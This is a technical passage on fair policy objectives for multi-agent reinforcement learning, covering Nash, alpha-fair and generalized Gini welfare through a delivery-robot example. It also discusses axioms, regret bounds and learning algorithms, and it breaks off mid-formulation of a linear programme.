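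The objection is that this makes the independence axiom empty, because describing outcomes finely enough removes any violation, including those with no good reason behind them. Bradley and Stefánsson say that such a redescription satisfies consequentialism formally but perhaps not in spirit. Defenders can answer by allowing only differences that matter morally. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, treats having had a chance to win as a fact about one person, so it can be part of that person's utility. He is less willing to include inequality between people in individual utilities, because he wants the criterion to deal with it explicitly. But if moral judgment decides which outcomes count as different, independence alone can't settle Diamond's case.

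Treating "A gets the good after a fair toss" as an outcome also creates a technical difficulty. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires a ranking of all lotteries over the outcomes, including those that give one outcome for certain. But no lottery can give this outcome for certain, because the toss wasn't fair if A was certain to get the good.

For the delivery robot, the redescription works if the coin is part of the environment. The designer can add a "toss" action, record the result in the state, and give a reward of 1.1 instead of 1 for a delivery that follows the result. The toss then has a higher expected value than a or b under an ordinary Markov reward. But if the robot randomises internally, the reward can't depend on the randomisation, because a delivery to A produces the same history as it would under a policy that always delivers to A.

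### Welfare functions that value the toss

Epstein and Segal keep expected utility for individuals, strong Pareto and continuity, but replace independence for the group with two other axioms:

- Mixture symmetry: if $P\sim Q$, then $pP+(1-p)Q\sim(1-p)P+pQ$. A toss that favors A by 2 to 1 is as good as one that favors B by 2 to 1.
- Randomisation preference: if the group is indifferent between $P$ and $Q$, but one member strictly prefers $P$ and another strictly prefers $Q$, then a fair coin toss between them is better than either.

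They prove that the group's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when a quadratic function of the individuals' expected utilities represents those preferences. The function must be strictly increasing, and it must rank the midpoint of any two different but equally good utility vectors above both. Along the straight line between two such vectors, welfare traces a parabola with equal heights at its ends, so it is symmetric about the midpoint, as mixture symmetry requires.

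If the function treats everyone alike and utilities are positive, one such family is

$$W=\lambda\sum_i u_i^2+\sum_{i\ne j}u_iu_j,\qquad 0\le\lambda<1.$$

As $\lambda$ approaches 1, this approaches the square of total utility, which ranks policies the same way as the sum. With two people and $\lambda=0$, it is twice the product of their utilities, so it ranks policies the same way as Nash welfare. In the delivery example, a and b each score $\lambda$ and the coin scores $(1+\lambda)/2$, which is higher for every $\lambda$ below 1.

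Mixture symmetry is restrictive enough to exclude Nash welfare, the product of utilities, for three people. The utility vectors (1, 2, 2) and (4, 1, 1) both have a product of 4. Mixing them with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 gives (2, 5/3, 5/3), with a product of about 5.56, while reversing the probabilities gives (3, 4/3, 4/3), with a product of about 5.33. Mixture symmetry would require these two products to be equal. Someone can therefore accept Diamond's objection without accepting a quadratic welfare function.

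A welfare function of expected utilities also ignores whether people win together, so it ties the coin toss between a and b with a shared coin toss between (1, 1) and (0, 0). To value both equal chances and equal outcomes, the designer can mix the two ways of computing welfare:

$$\delta\,W(\mathbb{E}[Z])+(1-\delta)\,\mathbb{E}[W(Z)].$$

Gilboa, Ben-Porath and Schmeidler (1997), in *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty*, discuss this kind of average for the Gini index. They show that the average belongs to a broader family of measures, each of which takes the lowest of several weighted averages, with weights that can vary across both people and chance events. *An Inequality Measure for Stochastic Allocations* instead adds a quadratic term for correlations between people to a generalized Gini function of average allocations.

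The table uses Gini weights of 2/3 and 1/3.

| Criterion | a or b | Coin between a and b | Coin between (1, 1) and (0, 0) | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of returns | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Quadratic with λ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Gini of expected returns | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Expected Gini | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Equal mix of the two Gini criteria | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

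Only the mixed criterion ranks the shared coin above the coin between a and b, and that coin above a and b.

Fudenberg and Levine (2010), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, show why no simpler criterion is enough. In their example, "I" care about how much money both "you" and I get. Suppose I think 8 for me and 5 for you is at least as good as 7 each. Now suppose we toss a coin, and heads gives me 1,000 and you nothing. I might then prefer 7 each on tails, to make up for your bad luck on heads. Independence forbids this, so the expected value of a standard fairness model, such as one that subtracts a penalty for inequality, can't produce such a preference.

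Fudenberg and Levine's impossibility theorem concerns equal outcomes. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each of us wins. You win on tails, and I prefer to win on tails with you rather than on heads. Suppose also that my preferences about my own risks don't depend on how they line up with yours. If you now win on heads instead, I must still prefer to win on tails, when you lose. But heads and tails are interchangeable, so I should prefer to win on heads with you. Transitive preferences therefore can't satisfy all three conditions. Their own combined criterion, a mix like the one above, gives up the condition on my own risks.

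### Judging only the outcomes

Fleurbaey thinks that valuing chances leads to a worse problem than violating independence. A designer who maximises Gini welfare of expected returns chooses the coin over c while knowing that either result will be worse than c by the same criterion. His own example is a change in the climate that will benefit either high or low latitudes at the expense of the other. If each region's expected welfare stays the same, a criterion based on expected welfare rates the change as harmless, even though both possible results are much more unequal than the present.

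Fleurbaey defends dominance by imagining an adviser who ranks outcomes as the designer does and also knows how the coin will land. The designer can tell in advance that the adviser will recommend c. The argument is persuasive if the descriptions of the outcomes leave nothing out, which Fleurbaey explicitly assumes, but a supporter of Diamond would say they leave out the fair toss.

Averaging realised welfare has its own problem, because it can favour an option that everyone likes less. Suppose a gamble gives everyone 4 or everyone 0 with equal probability, and the alternative gives everyone 1.5 for certain. Neither option creates inequality, and everyone prefers the gamble because its mean is 2. But a designer who adds up the square roots of people's utilities and averages the total over outcomes prefers the certain 1.5, because this gives about 1.22 per person, while the gamble gives an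 average of 1.

Fleurbaey avoids this by converting each outcome into its equally distributed equivalent, $e(u)$, the amount that would be as good as the actual outcome if everyone received it. With square roots and $n$ people, this is

$$e(u)=\Big(\frac1n\sum_i\sqrt{u_i}\Big)^2.$$

The gamble then scores 2 and the alternative 1.5. He proves that a criterion must rank options by the expected value of some such $e$, apart from possible ties, if it respects dominance and also respects unanimous preferences both when everyone faces the same risk and when there is no risk. This follows because dominance lets us replace each outcome with its equally distributed equivalent. Everyone then faces the same risk, so the group must follow their shared preference for the higher expected value. The average, the minimum and Gini functions whose weights add up to 1 can serve as $e$. For non-negative returns,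 the geometric mean can too, but the product cannot.

These criteria can still overrule preferences that everyone shares before the outcome is known. Fleurbaey replies that such unanimity rests on ignorance. Ann and Bob may be indifferent between getting 2 each for certain and a coin toss that gives one of them 4 and the other 0, but only because they don't know who will lose. The evaluator knows that one of them will, and gives priority to what the loser would want if they knew the outcome.

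That reply is weaker when only one person takes a risk. Suppose Bob has 2 for certain and Ann can exchange her certain 2 for an even chance of 4.1 or 0.1. Ann wants the gamble, and Bob is unaffected. Expected max-min welfare rejects it, because the expected minimum falls from 2 to 1.05. If Bob had 10, the same criterion would accept it. The dead also face no risk, so evaluating a risk to future people could require knowing how well off past generations were.

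### What every nonlinear criterion gives up

By Harsanyi's theorem, every complete, transitive and continuous ordering not given by a weighted sum violates either independence or Pareto indifference. Welfare of expected returns violates independence, and expected welfare violates Pareto indifference. Fleurbaey objects that mixing the two has the defects of both. In the table, the equal mix ranks the coin above c, though both of the coin's results are worse than c. It also ranks the shared coin above the other coin, though everyone is indifferent between them.

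Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, reached a related result for rules that pick one point from a set of possible utilities. A linear, Pareto-optimal rule must be utilitarian. Myerson interprets linearity as requiring that it make no difference whether society evaluates welfare before or after uncertainty resolves.

Weakening the axioms gives a designer little extra freedom. Fleurbaey proves that dominance still implies a weighted sum, apart from possible ties, if the group must also respect the wishes of any subgroup whose members all share the same risk while everyone else faces none. In Ann's gamble, that subgroup is Ann alone. A designer who cares about inequality must therefore be willing to refuse some gambles that Ann wants and Bob doesn't mind, or to choose some policies that turn out worse than a rejected option whatever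 happens.

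## How do Nash and alpha-fair objectives choose a policy?

A designer who accepts the costs of a nonlinear criterion still has to pick a welfare function. Nash welfare belongs to a family with one parameter, α, which sets how strongly the function favors people who are worse off. Ju, Ghosh and Shroff (2023), in *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning*, apply this family to expected returns. The alpha-fair objective is

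$$\sum_{i=1}^n f_\alpha\big(J_i(\pi)\big),\qquad f_\alpha(x)=\begin{cases}\log x & \text{if } \alpha=1,\\[2pt] \dfrac{x^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} & \text{for other } \alpha\ge 0.\end{cases}$$

At α = 0, the alpha-fair objective is the sum of returns. At α = 1, which engineers call proportional fairness, it is the logarithm of their product, so it ranks policies as Nash welfare does. As α approaches infinity, the best policy approaches the max-min one. The slope of $f_\alpha$ at $x$ is $x^{-\alpha}$, so if A has half of B's return, a small gain for A counts $2^\alpha$ times as much as the same gain for B. This factor is 1 at α = 0, 2 at α = 1 and 1,024 at α = 10.

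*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) writes the family as a generalized mean, $\big(\frac1n\sum_i x_i^p\big)^{1/p}$. With $p=1-\alpha$, this mean ranks positive returns in the same order as the alpha-fair objective and has the same units as the returns. For returns of (0.5, 1), the mean is 0.75 at α = 0, 0.71 at α = 1 and 0.67 at α = 2, and it falls towards the minimum, 0.5, as α increases.

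The product comes from John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining, in which two people choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over having no agreement. Proportional fairness arose separately in communication networks, where Frank Kelly, Aman Maulloo and David Tan used it in 1998 to set the rates at which users send data. *Fairness and stability of end-to-end congestion control* explains that users who adjust their rates in response to network feedback can end up at a proportionally fair division. In *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, Mo and Walrand (2000) extended the definition to the rest of the alpha-fair family and designed protocols that need only the information available at the two ends of a connection.

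Suppose one long connection crosses four links of capacity 1, and each link also carries one short connection. If the long connection sends at rate $x$, each short one can send at $1-x$. The total rate, $4-3x$, is highest when the long connection gets nothing. Max-min gives every connection 0.5. Proportional fairness maximises $\log x+4\log(1-x)$, which gives the long connection 0.2 and the others 0.8, because the long connection uses capacity on all four links.

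### A worked example

Now let the delivery robot have two options, a with returns (1, 0) and b with returns (0, 2). If it picks a with probability $q$, the expected returns are $(q,\ 2(1-q))$. Their sum, $2-q$, is highest at $q=0$, and their product, $2q(1-q)$, is highest at $q=0.5$. Max-min makes the two returns equal, so $q=2/3$. For any positive α, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

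$$q=\frac{1}{1+2^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}}.$$

| Objective | Probability of a | Returns (A, B) | Probability of a if b is worth 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (α = 0) | 0 | (0, 2) | 0 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.333 | (0.33, 1.33) | 0.005 |
| Nash (α = 1) | 0.5 | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 |
| α = 2 | 0.586 | (0.59, 0.83) | 0.934 |
| Max-min (α → ∞) | 0.667 | (0.67, 0.67) | 0.995 |

The last column measures B's return in units a hundredth of the size, but the deliveries are the same. With α = 2 or max-min, the robot now nearly always serves A, and with α = 0.5 it nearly always serves B. Nash welfare still gives each person an equal chance, because multiplying B's return by 100 multiplies the product by 100 under every policy. This property is called scale invariance. *Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) gives it as a reason to choose Nash welfare, but defines it as the choice staying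 the same when everyone's utility is multiplied by the same constant, which is a weaker property that every objective in the table has.

Scale invariance is a drawback if the 2 means something, for example if B really does get twice as much medicine. Nash welfare ignores the difference. (A later section discusses what to do when rewards share no common scale.)

Adding a constant to someone's return does change the Nash choice. If A gets an extra return of 1 under every policy, the product becomes $2(1+q)(1-q)$, which is largest when the robot always serves B. The designer therefore has to decide what return counts as zero for each person. In bargaining, zero is what each person would get without an agreement.

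Returns of zero or less also cause problems. Nash welfare ties (0, 100) with (0, 0), and it ties all policies if one person gets nothing under every policy. With two people, the product also ties (−1, −1) with (1, 1), while the logarithm is undefined at (−1, −1). A common remedy for zeros is to add a small number λ to each return before taking logarithms, but then the best policy depends on the units again. With λ = 0.1, the best $q$ is 0.475 when b is worth 2 and 0.5 when b is worth 1.

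### No positive sum of percentage gains

Let $J^*$ be the expected return vector with the highest Nash welfare, with every entry positive, and let $J$ be any other attainable vector. The attainable set is convex, so the agent can move a small fraction of the way from $J^*$ towards $J$. The sum of logarithms then changes at the rate on the left below, and since $J^*$ is already the best, this rate can't be positive:

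$$\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{J_i-J_i^*}{J_i^*}\ \le\ 0.$$

Each term is one person's percentage gain or loss, so no other policy gives a positive sum of percentage gains. Conversely, any vector satisfying the condition has the highest Nash welfare. To see this, add the inequalities $\log J_i\le\log J_i^*+(J_i-J_i^*)/J_i^*$ over all $i$, which hold because a logarithm never rises above its tangent line. For other values of α, the denominator becomes $(J_i^*)^\alpha$.

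In the worked example, switching from the Nash policy to plain a raises A's return by 100% and lowers B's by 100%, a total of zero. Switching from the max-min policy to the Nash policy lowers A's return by 25% and raises B's by 50%, a total gain of 25%. Because this total is positive, the max-min policy is not proportionally fair.

The condition can fail if the robot is not allowed to randomise. Suppose it must choose between (1, 1) and (3, 0.3). The first has the higher product (1 against 0.9), but switching to the second raises A's return by 200% and lowers B's by only 70%.

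Rearranging the condition gives $\sum_i J_i/J_i^*\le n$. If no policy gives anyone a negative return, no single term can exceed $n$, so the Nash policy gives each person at least $1/n$ of the most they could get from any policy. In *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Debmalya Mandal and Jiarui Gan state a weaker version that compares the Nash policy only with the max-min policy. In the network example, the Nash policy gives the long connection exactly a fifth of its maximum.

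Mandal and Gan also give four axioms that only Nash welfare satisfies, apart from increasing transformations of it, if every state has at least four actions:

- Pareto optimality: a policy that dominates another ranks above it.
- Anonymity: swapping people's names changes nothing.
- Continuity: a policy ranked between two others ties with some mixture of their occupancy measures.
- Ratios: the ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio between each person's returns under them.

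The product form comes mainly from the ratio axiom. With two people, anonymity ranks (2, 1) and (1, 2) equally. Going from (1, 2) to (2, 1) doubles A's return and halves B's, so by the ratio axiom any change that does this leaves welfare the same. The same argument works for any factor in place of 2, so only the product can matter. But someone who thinks the sizes of A's and B's returns are comparable has little reason to accept the ratio axiom.

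### Computing the best policy from expected returns

When the environment is known, the designer can find the policy with the highest Nash welfare of expected returns by solving

$$\max_{\mu\ge 0}\ \sum_{i=1}^n \log\Big(\sum_{s,x}\mu(s,x)R_i(s,x)\Big)$$

subject, for every state $s$, to

$$\sum_x \mu(s,x)=\rho(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',x'}P(s\mid s',x')\,\mu(s',x').$$

Here $\rho(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$, and $P$ gives the transition probabilities. The constraints describe the occupancy polytope, and the objective is concave because each term is the logarithm of a linear function, so standard solvers can find the optimum efficiently. Replacing the logarithm with $f_\alpha$ gives the other alpha-fair objectives. Ju and colleagues solve the equivalent problem for tasks of fixed length, using a separate occupancy measure for each time step.

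If there are too many states to list, the agent can use a policy gradient. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla\sum_i\log J_i=\sum_i\frac{\nabla J_i}{J_i}.$$

Each update follows a weighted sum of the objectives, with weight $1/J_i$ on person $i$, or $J_i^{-\alpha}$ for general α, so people who fall behind get more weight. At the Nash policy in the worked example, the weights are 2 for A and 1 for B. These weights tie a with b, so fixing them in advance would not single out the Nash policy. Agarwal, Aggarwal and Lan (2022), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Non-Linear Scalarization*, use the same rule and train a separate critic, a learned estimate of future return, for each objective. They tested their algorithms on problems including network scheduling.

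The agent has to estimate both $J_i$ and its gradient from sample runs. Ju and colleagues call their estimate of the combined gradient unbiased, but it is a ratio of two averages, which is generally biased. With a single run, person $i$'s return appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, leaving only the direction that makes the actions in that run more likely, regardless of their return. These directions average to zero over many runs, so a single-run estimate contains no information about how to improve the policy. The bias shrinks as the agent uses more runs per update. *Breaking The Bias Barrier In Concave Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* is also about bias in existing policy-gradient methods.

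### Learning in an unknown environment

An agent that doesn't know the environment loses welfare while it learns. Its regret is the total shortfall from the best policy's welfare, added up over all the episodes so far. Mandal and Gan and Ju and colleagues both limit regret through optimism, which gives the agent a reason to try actions it knows little about. In each episode, Ju and colleagues' algorithm does the following:

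1. It estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from past episodes, with a margin of error for each.
2. It sets every reward to the top of its margin. This is safe because welfare never falls when a reward rises.
3. It chooses the occupancy measure and the transition probabilities together, within the margins, to maximise welfare.
4. It follows the resulting policy for one episode and updates the estimates.

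Step 3 would normally require multiplying two unknowns, the occupancy of an action and the probability of the next state. Ju and colleagues avoid this by optimizing over the frequency of each combination of state, action and next state. The limits on the transition probabilities then become linear constraints, so the problem remains convex.

The table gives the main term of each regret bound after $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $n$ people, $S$ states and $K$ actions. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Rewards are at most 1 per step, and ε is a minimum return that every policy must give everyone.

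| Objective | Source | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of returns | Mandal and Gan | $nH^{n+1}S\sqrt{KT}$ | $n(H/2)^n\sqrt{SKT}$ |
| Sum of logarithms | Ju and colleagues | $nH^2S\sqrt{KT}\,/\,\varepsilon$ | none given |
| Alpha-fair | Ju and colleagues | $nH^2S\sqrt{KT}\,/\,\varepsilon^{\alpha}$ | none given |
| Max-min | both | $H^2S\sqrt{KT}$ | $\sqrt{HSKT}$ (Mandal and Gan) |

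All the upper bounds grow with the square root of $T$, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The bounds for the product also grow exponentially with the number of people, but most of this growth comes from the scale of the product rather than the difficulty of learning to be fair to many people. Each return can be as high as $H$, so the product can be as high as $H^n$, which is 100,000 for five people and ten steps. Dividing the upper bound by $H^n$ leaves $nHS\sqrt{KT}$, which grows only in proportion to $n$. In the example behind the lower bound, everyone has the same expected return, so the best policy for one person is the best for all, and the underlying task is an ordinary problem with a single reward.

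The logarithm avoids the exponential factor but requires everyone's return to stay above ε, because its slope grows without bound near zero. If ε is 0.1, the resulting factor is 10 for Nash welfare and 100 for α = 2. Ju and colleagues write that this factor decreases as α increases, but that is true only if ε is greater than 1.

They also give an algorithm for learning from a fixed set of recorded runs. It uses pessimism instead of optimism, subtracting the margin of error from each reward before solving the convex programme, because an agent that can't collect more data can't correct an overestimate. Its loss is at most $2n$ times the factor above, multiplied by the total uncertainty that the best fair policy would encounter. The recordings therefore need to cover what that policy does, but not everything the agent could do.

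Recent papers apply Nash welfare, the product of the agents' rewards, to bandit problems, in which a decision-maker repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. *Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* lets the decision-maker test some options before assigning them to agents, such as drivers who want passengers. Nash welfare is then calculated from observed rewards for the tested options and average rewards for the rest. In *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026), each option yields several kinds of reward, and each agent has its own weights for them. The method sets the probability of choosing each option to maximise the product of the agents' weighted sums.

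Having many people doesn't necessarily make the problem harder if they are interchangeable. Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, consider a platform that allocates opportunities to participants such as taxi drivers. Suppose the welfare function is concave, treats everyone alike and equals $x$ when everyone gets $x$. The geometric mean meets these conditions if returns are positive. Replacing everyone's return with the average then never lowers welfare, so welfare can't exceed the average return. The platform can reach this limit by maximising the average return and assigning drivers to roles at random. This guarantees equality only in expected returns. The method also fails when people differ, as in the worked example, where maximising the average means never serving A.

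### Why expected Nash welfare is hard to maximise

In the worked example, every policy has an expected Nash welfare of 0, because one person always gets nothing. When the robot makes several deliveries, the criterion can distinguish between policies, but it becomes much harder to optimise.

Fan and colleagues show this by starting from the problem of dividing indivisible goods. There are $m$ items and $n$ people, item $j$ is worth $u_{ij}$ to person $i$, and each person's utility is the sum over the items they get. In the sequential version, each state presents one item in turn, and each action gives it to one person, who receives a reward of $u_{ij}$. The episode ends after the last item. If the agent discounts future rewards, the designer can scale up the later ones to compensate. Each run of a policy then divides all the items, and its Nash welfare is that of the resulting division. Randomising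 doesn't help, because the average Nash welfare over several divisions can't exceed that of the best one.

In 2017, Euiwoong Lee proved that for some constant factor greater than 1, finding a division whose Nash welfare is within that factor of the best is NP-hard. The same is therefore true of finding a policy, so unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best expected Nash welfare in every environment, even among deterministic ones.

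If five parcels are worth 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 to both A and B, tossing a coin for each parcel gives each person an expected return of 6, which maximises the Nash welfare of expected returns. To maximise expected Nash welfare, the robot must instead find the division that gives each person exactly 6, with the two large parcels going to one person and the three small ones to the other. This is easy with five parcels, but the number of possible divisions between two people doubles with every extra parcel.

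The hardness result allows the number of people to grow with the problem. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, get around it by keeping that number fixed. They extend the Bellman equation to include time and the rewards received so far. Without discounting, if $z$ is the vector of running totals and $k$ the number of steps left, the equation takes the form

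$$V_k(s,z)=\max_x\ \mathbb{E}\big[V_{k-1}(s',\,z+r)\big],\qquad V_0(s,z)=W(z).$$

Rounding each total to one of 100 levels leaves 10,000 combinations of totals for two people, but $10^{20}$ for ten. Peng and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds an approximately optimal policy in pseudopolynomial time, meaning its running time is polynomial in the values of the numbers involved, but not necessarily in their number of digits. The welfare function also has to be smooth, so that small errors in the totals have little effect. The geometric mean isn't smooth near zero. If A's return is 1, raising B's from 0 to 0.01 raises welfare from 0 to 0.1.

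### Welfare Q-learning

Fan and colleagues' own algorithm, Welfare Q-learning, has no guarantee of getting close to the best policy. Its table stores a vector $Q(s,x)$ for each state and action, with an estimate of each person's future return. The agent also keeps the running totals $z$ for the current episode. After $c$ steps, in state $s$, it does the following:

1. With a small probability, it picks a random action. Otherwise it picks the action $x$ with the highest $W\big(z+\gamma^cQ(s,x)\big)$.
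2. It observes the reward vector $r$ and the next state $s'$.
3. It finds the action $x^*$ with the highest $W\big(Q(s',x^*)\big)$, ignoring the running totals.
4. It moves $Q(s,x)$ part of the way towards $r+\gamma Q(s',x^*)$.
5. It adds $\gamma^c r$ to $z$.

The agent therefore takes past rewards into account when it acts but not when it learns. This can lead it to the wrong policy, even in the original delivery example, with options (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). Suppose the robot makes two deliveries with almost no discounting. With one delivery left, step 3 always selects c, because a and b each have a Nash welfare of 0 on their own. The table's estimate for a first delivery to A is therefore (1.4, 0.4), as if c would follow, and its estimate for starting with c is (0.8, 0.8). Starting with c has the higher Nash welfare, 0.8 against 0.75, so the robot chooses c both times and ends with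 a Nash welfare of 0.8. Serving A and then B would give 1.

The convergence proof is also flawed. Fan and colleagues claim that, for any welfare function, the values converge to a unique table that further updates would leave unchanged. But some environments have no such table. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between (1, 0) and (0, 1), with $\gamma=0.9$. If the table ranked the first action higher, the agent would always take it, which is worth (10, 0) and has a Nash welfare of 0. Taking the second action once and then the first forever would be worth (9, 1), with a Nash welfare of 3, so the table would have to rank the second action higher. The same argument rules out a table that ranks the second action higher. The proof wrongly treats choosing the vector with the highest welfare as maximising each entry separately. With a shrinking learning rate, the values may still settle close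 to a tie, but that would need a different proof.

The algorithm nevertheless did well in two simulated environments. In the first, a taxi carries one passenger at a time between fixed pairs of origins and destinations, with an unlimited supply of passengers for each pair. Each pair counts as one user, and each completed trip gives that user a reward of 30, while an invalid pick-up or drop-off carries a penalty of 10. In the second, an agent on a 5 × 5 grid collects gold, gems and swords, which appear and disappear at random. Each type of resource counts as one user, and each item collected gives that user a reward of 10.

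Fan and colleagues averaged the results over 50 runs and recorded scores every 10,000 steps. They compared Welfare Q-learning with:

- a weighted sum, with the weights that a grid search found best for Nash welfare;
- the same learned table, used without the running totals;
- a mixture that serves one user at a time and switches at fixed intervals, with the best interval chosen by a search.

Welfare Q-learning had the highest Nash welfare in both environments, though the paper plots the scores without listing them. In the taxi environment, the weighted sum earned the highest total reward but the lowest Nash welfare, because it served the shortest trips and neglected the others. The mixture came close to Welfare Q-learning when it switched every 227 steps. It did worse at gathering resources, because an agent looking for gold ignores a nearby sword. Learning took longer as the number of users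 grew.

A further test changed the reward for swords to 50. The weighted-sum agent, which had been neglecting swords, now collected them and neglected gems. The Nash agent collected roughly the same mix as before, as scale invariance predicts.

These results show that running totals help, but not how close the algorithm comes to an optimal policy, because none of the baselines is known to be optimal. Peng and colleagues later reported that their approximation algorithm can substantially outperform other methods.

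Both algorithms rely on tables, which limits them to small environments. Peng, Pauwels and Baier (2025), in *Multi-objective utility actor critic with utility critic for nonlinear utility function*, instead train a critic to predict expected utility directly. Kim and colleagues point out that standard offline algorithms, which learn from recorded runs, need only minor changes to maximise expected welfare once the state includes running totals. They reward each increase in welfare, rather than only the final result, to give the agent more frequent feedback. Nash welfare, however, is a geometric mean, so it stays at 0 until everyone has received something. A robot serving ten people would get no reward until it served the tenth. Adding a small λ to each return provides earlier feedback, but the objective is then no longer scale invariant.

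## How do generalized Gini objectives choose a policy?

Generalized Gini welfare also favors people who are worse off, but it weights them by rank instead of by how little they have. If all the weights are positive, a robot's first delivery raises welfare, which isn't true of Nash welfare. Generalized Gini welfare also allows negative returns, as when they measure time spent waiting.

### Weights that follow rank

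In 1988, Ronald Yager introduced ordered weighted averages as a way to combine several criteria. Sort the expected returns from lowest to highest, so that $J_{(1)}\le\dots\le J_{(n)}$, and compute

$$W(J)=\sum_{k=1}^n w_k\,J_{(k)},$$

where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. For three people, weights of (1, 0, 0) give the minimum, (0, 1, 0) the median and (0, 0, 1) the maximum. Equal weights give the average.

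The generalized Gini functions, which John Weymark studied in 1981, are the ones whose weights never increase from the worst-off person to the best-off. They are named after the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount. With weights $w_k=(2(n-k)+1)/n^2$, welfare equals the average return multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient. For two people, these weights are 0.75 for the worse-off and 0.25 for the better-off.

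There is another way to write the same function, without sorting:

$$W(J)=\min_\sigma\ \sum_{i=1}^n w_{\sigma(i)}\,J_i,$$

where $\sigma$ ranges over all the ways to assign the $n$ weights to the $n$ people. To see why, suppose an assignment gives a worse-off person a smaller weight than a better-off one. Swapping their two weights lowers the total, so the assignment with the lowest total must put the largest weight on the worst-off person, the next largest on the next person, and so on. Each assignment gives a linear function of $J$, and the minimum of several linear functions is concave and piecewise linear.

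Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, require a fair policy to be Pareto-optimal, to treat equal users equally, and to satisfy the transfer principle, under which welfare rises when some return moves from a better-off user to a worse-off one, provided the amount is smaller than the gap between them. Generalized Gini welfare meets all three requirements if the weights are positive and strictly decreasing. It can also rise when some of the return is lost in the transfer. With weights of (0.75, 0.25), taking 1 from B raises welfare if more than a third of it reaches A and A remains worse off.

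### Lorenz dominance

Let $L_k(J)$ be the sum of the $k$ lowest returns. One policy Lorenz-dominates another if $L_k$ is at least as high for every $k$ and higher for at least one. Rearranging the definition of Gini welfare gives

$$W(J)=\sum_{k=1}^n (w_k-w_{k+1})\,L_k(J),\qquad w_{n+1}=0.$$

When the weights decrease, no coefficient is negative, so a policy that Lorenz-dominates another has at least as much Gini welfare. Conversely, suppose one policy does at least as well as another under all decreasing weights. Then each of its sums $L_k$ must be at least as high as the other's, because weights of $1/k$ on the $k$ worst-off people and 0 on the rest give a welfare of $L_k/k$.

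Lorenz dominance ranks more pairs of policies than Pareto dominance. In the original delivery example, every mixture of a and b is on the Pareto front, but the fair coin has the highest value of both $L_1$ (0.5) and $L_2$ (1). It therefore Lorenz-dominates every other policy, and any strictly decreasing weights select it.

### A worked example

The choice of weights matters more when the two options differ in value. Take the example from the previous section again, with a giving (1, 0), b giving (0, 2), and $q$ the probability of a. The expected returns are $(q,\ 2(1-q))$, and A is worse off as long as $q$ is below 2/3. In that range,

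$$W=w_1q+2w_2(1-q)=2w_2+q\,(w_1-2w_2).$$

Welfare rises with $q$ if $w_1$ is more than twice $w_2$, which means $w_1$ is above 2/3. Once $q$ passes 2/3, B is the worse off of the two and welfare always falls.

| Weights | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 2/3 | q = 1 | Best q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), the average | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.4 | 0 |
| (2/3, 1/3) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | anything from 0 to 2/3 |
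| (0.75, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 2/3 |
| (1, 0), max-min | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 | 2/3 |

A tiny change in the weights around 2/3 increases A's deliveries from zero to two-thirds. No Gini weights make $q=0.5$, the policy with the highest Nash welfare, the only optimal policy, even though no other policy Lorenz-dominates it. Weighted sums have the same limitation on a flat side of the polytope of returns. By contrast, the optimal $q$ under alpha-fair objectives moves smoothly through all values between 0 and 2/3 as α varies.

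Gini welfare also depends on the units the designer uses to measure each person's return. If b is worth 200 instead of 2, the policy switches at a first weight of about 0.995, so a robot with weights of (0.75, 0.25) always serves B.

Increasing weights violate the transfer principle and make the function non-concave. With weights of (0.25, 0.75), the score in this example is 1.5 at $q=0$, 0.67 at $q=2/3$ and 0.75 at $q=1$. A learner that starts at $q=0.8$ and only moves in the direction that raises the score ends at $q=1$, with half the best score. Other orders of weights can make the function neither concave nor convex, as with the median of three objectives, which has weights (0, 1, 0). An equal mixture of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) raises the median from 0 to 1/3, while an equal mixture of (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) lowers it from 1 to 2/3.

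### The linear programme

When the designer knows the environment and the weights decrease, a linear programme finds the best policy. The most direct version has one constraint for each assignment of weights to people, but ten people have 3,628,800 assignments. The sums $L_k$ lead to a much smaller programme, because

$$L_k(J)=\max_t\Big(k\,t-\sum_{i=1}^n\max(0,\ t-J_i)\Big).$$

As $t$ rises, $kt$ grows at rate $k$, while the sum grows at a rate equal to the number of people whose return is below $t$. The difference therefore peaks when $t$ equals the $k$-th lowest return, where it equals the sum of the $k$ lowest returns.

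Let $c_k=w_k-w_{k+1}$, and let $d_{ik}$ be a variable that stands for person $i$'s shortfall below $t_k$. The programme is

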